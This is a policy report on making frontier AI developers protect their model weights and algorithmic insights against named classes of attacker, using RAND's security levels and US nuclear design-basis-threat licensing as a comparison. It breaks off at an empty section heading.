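# Legal and regulatory ways to require AI developers to withstand defined classes of attacker

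## Security levels defined by the attacker they must stop

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Statutes usually define them by scale, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. These companies most need to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the companies have argued over how strong that protection should be and whether the law should require it. One way to set the level of protection is to name the kind of attacker a developer would have to withstand, such as an amateur, a criminal gang or a state intelligence service. Nuclear operators already work under such a rule. To keep their licence, they must be able to defeat the attacker described in a written standard called the design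 basis threat. AI developers need no licence, so a similar duty for them would need a different legal basis.

The case for guarding weights starts with the fact that training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, or how its parts connect, but that is far less information and it may be possible to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on AI security, added in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer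 loses control over who uses the model and for what. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The possible thieves range from hobbyist hackers through criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees to foreign intelligence services. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Companies can also copy a rival's model without breaking in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based AI companies were using distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation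 Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists their targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation does not steal the weights, but a good enough imitation can be almost as useful to the thief.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Most of the debate uses terms from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is also the source of the cost figures above. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, reading the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, and armed break-ins.

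The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table defines each class by the attackers' resources and gives illustrative examples.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
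| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
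| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 includes both a senior researcher with a grudge and a ransomware gang, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations reach OC5.

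RAND asked its experts, for example, how likely a single operation would be to find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor has not yet discovered, against an average technology company with only basic protection. They put the chance at no more than 20 per cent for an OC1 attacker, 20 to 40 per cent for OC2, 60 to 80 per cent for OC3, and above 80 per cent for both classes of state operation. An operation counted as successful if it made real progress towards stealing the weights, even if it fell well short of doing so.

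RAND used these scores to set requirements. It places a defence in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above the minimum, meaning that the attacker has more than a 20 per cent chance of carrying out the attack. Defences against individual zero-days therefore start at the second level. Defences against candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own agent hired, start at the fourth, because the chance is 20 per cent or less up to OC3 but rises to between 40 and 60 per cent for OC4 and above 80 per cent for OC5.

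These odds apply to one attempt by one attacker. If ten OC2 attackers each made one independent attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. The scores are also rough averages of opinion, and some will be out of date. In 2024 RAND gave even an OC4 operation no more than a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation, but noted that the nature of this attack could change very quickly. The American agencies' warning two years later was about companies rather than spies, which suggests that the attack had changed.

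The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. For each level, RAND set a benchmark of measures it considered roughly the minimum, and each benchmark includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; access logs; internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
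| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; an insider-threat programme; attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Confidential computing, which protects the weights while they are in use; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers of security |

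Some of the measures are existing government standards. The SL3 benchmark includes the top tier of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US defence department's scheme for checking contractors' security. SL4 includes the strictest baseline for cloud services sold to the federal government, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to top-secret compartmented information. Each standard is one item on a longer list, so a company could meet the standard without reaching the security level.

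SL5 is also defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by its class. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to achieve it.

### Three kinds of duty

A law can require a developer to disclose how it protects its model weights, to take listed measures, or to withstand a stated class of attacker. Several developers already make such disclosures voluntarily. A duty to take measures specifies the steps, such as keeping weights off laptops and having two people approve any access to them. An attacker-class requirement specifies the result, such as stopping an OC3 operation, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

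A disclosure requirement is the easiest kind to enforce. A regulator can see whether the document exists and can later hold the company to what it said. Checking a list of required measures takes a visit, but an auditor can work through them one at a time. An attacker-class requirement can't be checked against a list, because it is met only if that attacker has no way in. An attacker could steal a spare copy of the weights from a weaker server even if the other defences were thorough, and RAND stressed that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Compliance therefore has to be shown by a test or by expert judgement.

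Tests work better for the lower classes of attacker. A regulator could plausibly hire ten experienced professionals for a few months to imitate an OC3 gang. The developer fails if they get in, but if they don't, the result shows only that this team could not do it in that time. No private tester can assemble 1,000 people for several years, with a billion dollars and a state's stock of secret exploits, so a test of defenses against OC5 can only sample what the real attacker might try.

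The remaining option is expert judgement, but RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights are unsafe if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. A developer contesting a fine could probably find a qualified witness for either view.

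Even a theft might not prove that a system fell short of SL4, since a system that stops *most* OC4 operations meets the definition even if it fails to stop one. The regulator would also have to show which class of attacker the thief belonged to, possibly long afterwards, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go unnoticed for years.

There are still good reasons to want the harder duty. Lists go out of date, and RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. A requirement that names the attacker obliges the developer to keep up as attack methods change. However, RAND called the benchmarks for its levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offered them as information for security teams. A legislator could combine the two approaches by naming the attacker in the duty and normally accepting a list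 of measures as proof of compliance. This would make the inspector's work manageable, but it would require trusting whoever wrote the list.

### The SL5 standard and the protection of algorithmic insights

A draft list of this kind now exists for the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency contributed, though not all of them necessarily endorse the result. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

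The design centres on a network with no outside connection. This network contains "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Anything larger than the cap allows must travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites. Rooms follow the construction rules for facilities that hold America's most sensitive intelligence, and staff enter in pairs.

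The draft also shows the limits of private rules. It has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the room, whereas an official does so under the government's version of those construction rules. It replaces government clearances with five tiers of private vetting, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the strongest feasible approximation. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough against such an attacker, or whether classified contracts or new legal authority would be needed. They also point out that the security model of commercial AI chips excludes physical attack. A developer could follow all of version 0.1 and still have no independent confirmation that it had reached SL5.

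The other addition concerns what the law should protect. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extended RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but a thief with the chips and engineers to use a stolen insight can improve every model they train afterwards.

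Insights are also harder to protect, because they live in code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a short conversation. With 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including former employees and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker classes as the levels for weights and add further measures. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that as few people as possible know the whole of anything important. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships, and ISL5 adds on-site living quarters. Experts from intelligence mostly thought the costly physical measures were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

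A law that requires "level 4" security is incomplete until it also names the asset to be protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. A statute that covered only weights could leave insights exposed, even though they are the more durable secret. But protecting insights at the higher levels would involve regulating where researchers travel and whom they see, which is a much more intrusive requirement for a government to impose.

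### What level developers reach now

Public estimates put the leading developers around SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were well behind. She added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates SL2 to SL3 for most companies. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates SL3.

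The most recent figure comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) has the same wording, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, has only "below". All three articles are based on the Financial Times report, so they are a single piece of evidence that rests on two unnamed people.

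Known break-ins are only weak evidence of how secure the companies are. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. A startup has far fewer resources than a state, so the episode is evidence against any claim to SL4, but controlling two accounts falls well short of obtaining the model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, but using a model is different from copying it. The estimates roughly agree and may well be right, but nobody outside the companies can check them, so a court or regulator could not rely on them.

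### The four parts of a legal hook

To replace such guesses with an enforceable requirement, a government needs a legal hook, meaning an existing or proposed power, such as a statute, contract or export licence, to which it can attach a security duty. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, takes the regulation of nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons as its model. It combines government standards, independent examiners and consequences for companies that fall short. A working hook has four parts: those three and the underlying obligation.

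- **A duty** binds particular companies to protect particular assets, whether weights, insights or both.
- **A standard** settles how much protection is enough. It can name an attacker class, list measures, or do both.
- **An inspector** decides whether the developer meets the standard. For SL4 and SL5 that takes people who know how state services operate, and much of that knowledge is classified.
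- **A sanction** makes failure cost more than compliance. At the upper levels compliance means new buildings, slower research and years of preparation, so a small fine would change little.

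## How nuclear licensing requires protection against a defined attacker

American nuclear law has all four parts of a legal hook, and the operating licence connects them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to run a reactor without one. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the ban in section 50.10. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences and sets their conditions. A company cannot start its reactor unless it satisfies the NRC that its guards and barriers are adequate.

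### From the first design basis threat to the 2007 rule

The NRC has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. It began staging mock attacks on power plants in 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and the guards did badly at first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* reports that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of them (47 per cent) the attackers got far enough to cause a simulated meltdown. The group, an advocacy organisation critical of the NRC, adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests and that the industry then pressed the agency to close the programme.

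After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC suspended its exercises, studied intelligence about likely attackers and consulted other agencies and the industry. On 29 April 2003 it ordered power plants and certain fuel plants to defend against a stronger attacker. The orders meant more guards and patrols, extra barriers, vehicle checks further from the buildings and closer screening of employees, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The NRC could act by order because every operator already held a licence that the agency could modify. The agency took almost four more years to write similar duties into a general rule.

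In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required mock attacks at least once every three years and directed the NRC to revise the design basis threat. The Act listed twelve factors that the agency "shall consider", including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, inside help and threats from the air. The NRC interpreted this as leaving it free to reject factors after considering them. It adopted some, such as multiple teams and attacks from the water, and left out others.

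The public sent 919 comments on the draft rule, and several commenters wanted plants to withstand about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing an official report that counted four separate hijackings, and said it had used a statistical analysis to set its own number, which it keeps secret. A citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had also petitioned for shields to protect reactors from a jumbo jet. When it proposed the rule, the NRC considered airports and airlines the better place to stop such an attack, and the final rule's list of attacks includes none from the air.

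The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) shows that four commissioners approved the rule and the fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved of part of it. Opponents challenged the rule in court, but in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld it, including the decision to leave out air attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) records that a separate rule of March 2009 did require plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats.

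The NRC described the threat as a set of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". The agency was therefore deciding how much of the defence a company should bear, as well as estimating what attackers could do. RAND's classes describe only attackers, so a legislator who adopted them in a similar rule for AI would still have to decide how much of the defence AI companies should be responsible for.

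### The attacker and the site's duty

eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* publicly describes the attacker in less than a page. The attackers may attack in one group or several, using force, stealth or deception. They have military training, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to target. They also have help from an insider, who might pass on information, disable alarms or join in the violence. Their equipment includes automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. The plant must also be ready for an insider threat, for bombs in trucks or boats, and for "a cyber attack", which the text doesn't describe further.

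Non-public "adversary characteristics documents", which draw largely on intelligence, specify the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs. The NRC can update these details as the threat changes without amending the regulation, provided they stay within its wording. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the attacker the documents describe is realistic.

The defined threat has two versions. Power reactors must prevent sabotage, while plants that handle large quantities of weapons-grade material must also prevent theft. The NRC oversees only two such plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. These plants are a closer parallel to an AI developer than a reactor is, because the attacker wants to steal something. But a uranium thief has to carry the material past the guards, and the owner can discover the loss by checking the stock, whereas copying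 model weights leaves the original in place.

Section 73.55 of the same regulations requires the operator of a power reactor to run a physical protection programme that can stop the design basis threat from causing serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The operator identifies its "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment whose loss would probably lead to such damage, and plans its defence around them. The NRC reviews and approves the plan.

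Besides requiring a plant to withstand this class of attacker, the section requires specific measures, including at least ten armed responders, clear ground along the plant's barriers and a minimum level of lighting. These measures are minimums, and meeting them does not prove compliance, because a plant that has them all could still lose to the mock attackers.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to remove much of the list. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would drop the minimum of ten responders and the details about barriers, searches and lighting, but keep the duty to defend against the design basis threat. Plants could rely on the police for some or all of their armed response, but would need the Commission's approval to rely on outsiders alone. A reactor whose design gave attackers no way to cause a dangerous release, even with no guards or operators to intervene, would be exempt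 from most of section 73.55. The agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

The proposal carries out President Trump's May 2025 executive order to reduce the burden of nuclear regulation. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the regime will come closer to a pure attacker-class requirement and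 will depend more on tests to show whether a plant complies.

### Mock attacks and their results

Those tests are force-on-force exercises, mock armed attacks on a working plant. In 2025, each NRC inspection took two separate weeks on site. In the first, inspectors toured the plant, studied its defences and played out attacks on a model of it. With advisers from US Special Operations Command, they then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points. The mock attackers had about two weeks to plan and rehearse, during which the operator could object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

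In the second week, the attackers tried to reach a complete target set and simulate destroying it, using laser equipment and blank ammunition. One team of guards fought them while another protected the plant from real threats. Inspectors watched the mock attack and the operator's review of it.

Guards usually win the NRC's mock attacks. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, of which 30 were rated "effective", two "ineffective" and one "marginal", meaning that the guards lost part of the target set but not all of it. Eight exercises were rated ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The 2025 failure rate was about 6 per cent, compared with the 47 per cent reported for the 1990s, but the older figure is a share of plants and the newer one is a share of exercises.

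Some of the improvement is probably real, since plants have added guards and barriers since 2001. But operators also know when the mock attacks are coming and have had years to learn how the NRC tests them. According to an NRC staff paper, the exercises still expose weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans, even at sites the NRC has tested several times. This is good evidence for testing AI developers too, because inspectors could miss similar weaknesses if they only read a written account of the developers' defences.

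The exercises are a less useful model for defending a network. Separate inspections cover the plants' computer systems, and in 2025 these produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature. Still, computer security had the most findings, and it matters most to an AI developer, whose weights are more likely to be stolen over a network than physically carried off the site.

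### Who supplies the mock attackers

The nuclear industry manages the mock attackers who test its plants' security. The NRC describes two teams, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra. In 2019 the commissioners agreed to let operators set up more teams, with the agency's approval. A company that manages the attackers has an interest in seeing them lose, and the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

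When the NRC led an exercise, it required an attacking team independent of the site. Its inspectors and the military advisers supervised that team. The NRC also provided standard laser equipment and wrote the scenarios itself, with little input from the operator. None of these safeguards applies when the NRC only observes an exercise that the operator runs.

Operators will soon run all of the mock-attack exercises. The industry asked in July 2025 for an end to NRC-led exercises. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed a smaller change, under which the NRC would choose the targets and the operator could write the detailed scenario. The commissioners went further in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the agency will only observe a single exercise run by the operator. The commissioners also asked staff to plan for "moving away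 from" the laser equipment and mock attackers that the NRC provides.

Other changes make the exercises easier to pass. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) includes an industry-developed scoring system to cap how many of the design basis attacker's capabilities one scenario can use. The staff also plan to stop simulating some tactics, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, because these are hard to stage fairly. The staff acknowledge that the changes could make it look as though the exercises no longer test the whole threat.

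Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their own plants best and would make the scenarios more realistic. That may be true, but knowing the plant also helps an operator avoid testing its weak points. Under the Act, the Commission "shall conduct" evaluations that include the exercises, and opponents could argue that watching an operator test itself doesn't meet that requirement. An AI law that relied on tests would face the same pressure over time to let developers test themselves, and would be safer if it specified who picks the attackers and who writes the scenario.

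### Safeguards Information and staff vetting

A nuclear site's managers need to know about the attacker they must defend against. The NRC shares some of this information under a legal category called Safeguards Information, which covers sensitive but unclassified details of threats and site security. People need a reason to see it and must pass a background check, but they don't need a national security clearance. Some threat documents are classified, and a licensee that needs them must obtain a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may hold classified information.

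Anyone who receives Safeguards Information must protect it, "whether or not a licensee of the Commission", according to the eCFR, so a consultant or supplier has the same duty as the operator. Congress could create a similar category for AI, so that an agency could describe foreign attack methods to a developer's engineers without getting each of them a security clearance. This would work less well for OC5, the class of the most capable attackers, because an intelligence agency might be unwilling to declassify what it knows about them.

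The rules also cover the insider in the design basis threat. Section 73.56 requires staff to undergo a background investigation and a psychological assessment before they can enter a plant's protected areas unescorted, and colleagues must then keep watching for worrying behaviour. Separate rules cover drug and alcohol tests and limits on fatigue. The vetting programme must be in place before nuclear fuel arrives on site, but the NRC's June proposal would postpone this until workers load the fuel into the reactor. The agency reasons that fresh fuel does not become more dangerous until then. Model weights lack a similarly safe early stage because a thief can use a partly trained model.

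### From a notice of violation to a lost licence

A plant does not lose its licence for losing a mock attack. The NRC grades security findings at power plants by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a green finding. The operator had to correct the problem and, where necessary, provide temporary protection in the meantime, but the NRC usually took no further action.

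The NRC responds to more serious failures with escalating sanctions, starting with a notice of violation, a formal statement that the operator has broken a requirement. It can add a civil penalty (a fine) or issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence. It also ranks some violations by severity from IV up to I, including deliberate ones and those with actual consequences for security. Several serious findings at one plant can lead to extra inspections and eventually an order to shut it down.

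The agency rarely uses the upper steps. Only two of its 64 security findings in 2025 led to tougher enforcement, and it published no details of either, to keep attackers from learning about the weaknesses. The low number may mean that operators comply because the threat of closure is credible, or that the agency grades them leniently. The public figures aren't enough to tell which.

The NRC can also issue an order because of a risk to public safety or national security, even if the operator has broken no rule. It can therefore require stronger protection, as it did in 2003, without proving that a defence fell short of some attacker class or waiting for an attack to show that the old protection was too weak.

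Under the 2026 reforms, which NRC staff recommended and the commissioners approved, losing to the mock attackers will no longer by itself count as a violation or a finding. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and will drop the figures given above from its annual report to Congress. The staff argue that the labels created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios, and that simulations can distort the result. They also list the objection that operators may seem less accountable. Losing the public figures is a serious drawback, because they are almost the only evidence outsiders have of whether the guards could stop an attack.

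### The enemy-of-the-state exclusion

The nuclear duty has an exception that is important for AI. Section 50.13 does not require a reactor applicant to provide "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation, *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, dates it to September 1967. The rule arose from a dispute over two planned reactors in Florida, which an opponent said should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the exception in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

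The exclusion is still in force. The NRC used the same wording in the new licensing rules it wrote for advanced reactors in 2026 (CustomsMobile, *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts*).

Section 50.13 is compatible with the design basis threat if the threat is defined by the attackers' capabilities and not by who sent them. The plant must then stop a force of the specified strength whoever is behind it, and section 50.13 excuses it from preparing for anything that only a hostile state could bring, such as an air force. Otherwise the two rules would seem to conflict, because a squad of trained attackers who are willing to die could easily be enemies of the United States, and the term "other person" in section 50.13 is broad enough to include terrorists.

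If an AI law copied the principle behind the nuclear exclusion, that defence against foreign states is the government's job, developers would have a strong argument against any duty to meet SL4 or SL5, because those levels are meant to stop foreign intelligence services. Copying the exact wording of section 50.13 might not exclude those services. The section covers "attacks and destructive acts" but does not mention covert theft, and it does not define "enemy", so lawyers could argue over whether the word covers a rival state that spies in peacetime.

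That principle suits reactors better than it suits model weights. A foreign attack on a reactor would be an act of war, which the armed forces exist to deter and answer. Theft of weights can happen in peacetime without anyone noticing, and the government doesn't guard a private company's network as it guards the country's airspace. If the law excuses the developer from defending against foreign attacks, quite possibly nobody will defend the weights. Otherwise, Congress would be asking the developer for something it has never asked of a nuclear operator, and would probably have to offer intelligence, vetting and perhaps money in return.

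### What depends on the licence

The licence matters most before anything has gone wrong. It lets the NRC approve a security plan before the reactor starts, keep inspectors permanently on site and tighten the requirements for every operator at once. The NRC can also realistically threaten to close a reactor by withdrawing its licence. A government that found an AI developer's security inadequate would have no such licence to withdraw.

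Much of the rest of the nuclear regime could be applied to AI without a licence. An agency with access to intelligence could write a design basis threat for AI, with a public outline and a secret annex, and a statute or contract could refer to it. The statute or contract could also require staff vetting and mock attacks. Financial regulators already test banks with simulated attacks. Information rules like those for Safeguards Information would need a statute but not a licence, since the nuclear rules already bind people who don't hold one.

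A government needs only a statute to impose fines, but without a licence to revoke, it may not be able to force a developer to comply. A nuclear operator that refuses to build a better barrier can lose the right to run its reactor, whereas an AI developer that refused to isolate its network could pay the fine and keep training, unless the government also controlled something else it needed.

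## 2023 and 2024: the first attempts to license AI developers or order them to be secure

In 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI executives proposed licensing AI developers. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (Washington Times, 2023). According to the law firm Pillsbury, at least four senators at the hearing supported a new federal agency for AI: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

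Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, also called for licensing in Senate testimony and connected it to security. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on requiring official approval for advanced models, quotes his call for "certain guarantees of security" before companies deploy them. Matheny could not cite RAND's report on security levels to specify how strong the guarantees should be, because it came out only in 2024.

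### The case for licensing

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) made a detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argued that a fine punishes a company after it has broken a rule, whereas a licence lets the government check beforehand, as it does with airlines, drug makers and banks. Checking beforehand matters for theft because a developer cannot recall stolen weights, however large the fine.

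A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug, but it would come too late to prevent thefts that occur before release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might also license development, and could require adequate protection against theft before training began. They added that some of the risk arises when companies test and use models internally before release, and that a regulator involved that early would learn more about the technology.

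American law has precedents for this. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it. People who keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must generally register with the government, follow handling rules, assess who could get access and admit inspectors. The pathogen rules are the closer match for model weights because they apply to possessing the material, even if the holder sells nothing.

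Anderljung and colleagues considered licences justified only for the riskiest AI, where other regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and they did not ask for it straight away. A milder option was a regulator that could inspect and fine developers.

### Objections and replies

One objection was that licensing would entrench large companies, possibly including Altman's own. Compliance costs are hardest on newcomers, and a company that holds one of a few licences faces less competition. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk and proposed subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against abuses of market dominance. They also noted that a threshold based on training computation would mostly affect companies that could afford to comply. This last point is more convincing for SL2 or SL3 than for SL5, whose isolated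 buildings and vetted staff might strain even a company that can pay for a large training run.

The lack of an agreed standard was a more immediate problem. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued in the week of the hearing that Altman's proposal "isn't ready for prime time". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise thought that someone had to define the key elements before the government could license AI firms properly. According to *Certified Safe*, by August 2024 nobody had both set out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models and assessed whether it would work.

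Anderljung and colleagues agreed that the standards were at an early stage, and wanted governments to support work on them first and make them binding later. A licensing statute can also leave the details to an agency, as the nuclear statute does. For weight security, the objection has weakened since RAND published its security levels and the SL5 Task Force published its draft, but neither is a finished legal standard.

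A licensing scheme also needs a competent agency, and the United States had none for AI. Officials who know less than the companies they regulate have to rely on what those companies tell them, and may end up serving the industry's interests. Anderljung and colleagues proposed recruiting more AI experts, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before working for a company they had regulated.

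They also worried that early rules could become outdated but hard to change, that a government could abuse its power over who may build AI, and that developers might move abroad. To discourage developers from moving, they suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, since a developer would still want those customers. The developer would remain subject to the law, but the weights could be in a foreign data centre that American inspectors have no right to enter.

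In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline for AI legislation that included licensing developers. The framework, listed in AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), proposes an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. Licensees would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, but the listed conditions do not include protecting model weights. The framework addresses foreign access separately through export controls and sanctions, which limit what a company may send abroad but do not make its weights harder to steal.

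Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but AGORA still listed the framework as unenacted in September 2024. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

While Congress discussed licences, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme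 to detect insider threats and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

The insider programme had to be consistent with the protection each company gave its most valuable secrets, so a company that protected its secrets badly had promised little. The commitment covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. It gave outsiders no right to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking it. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

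### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

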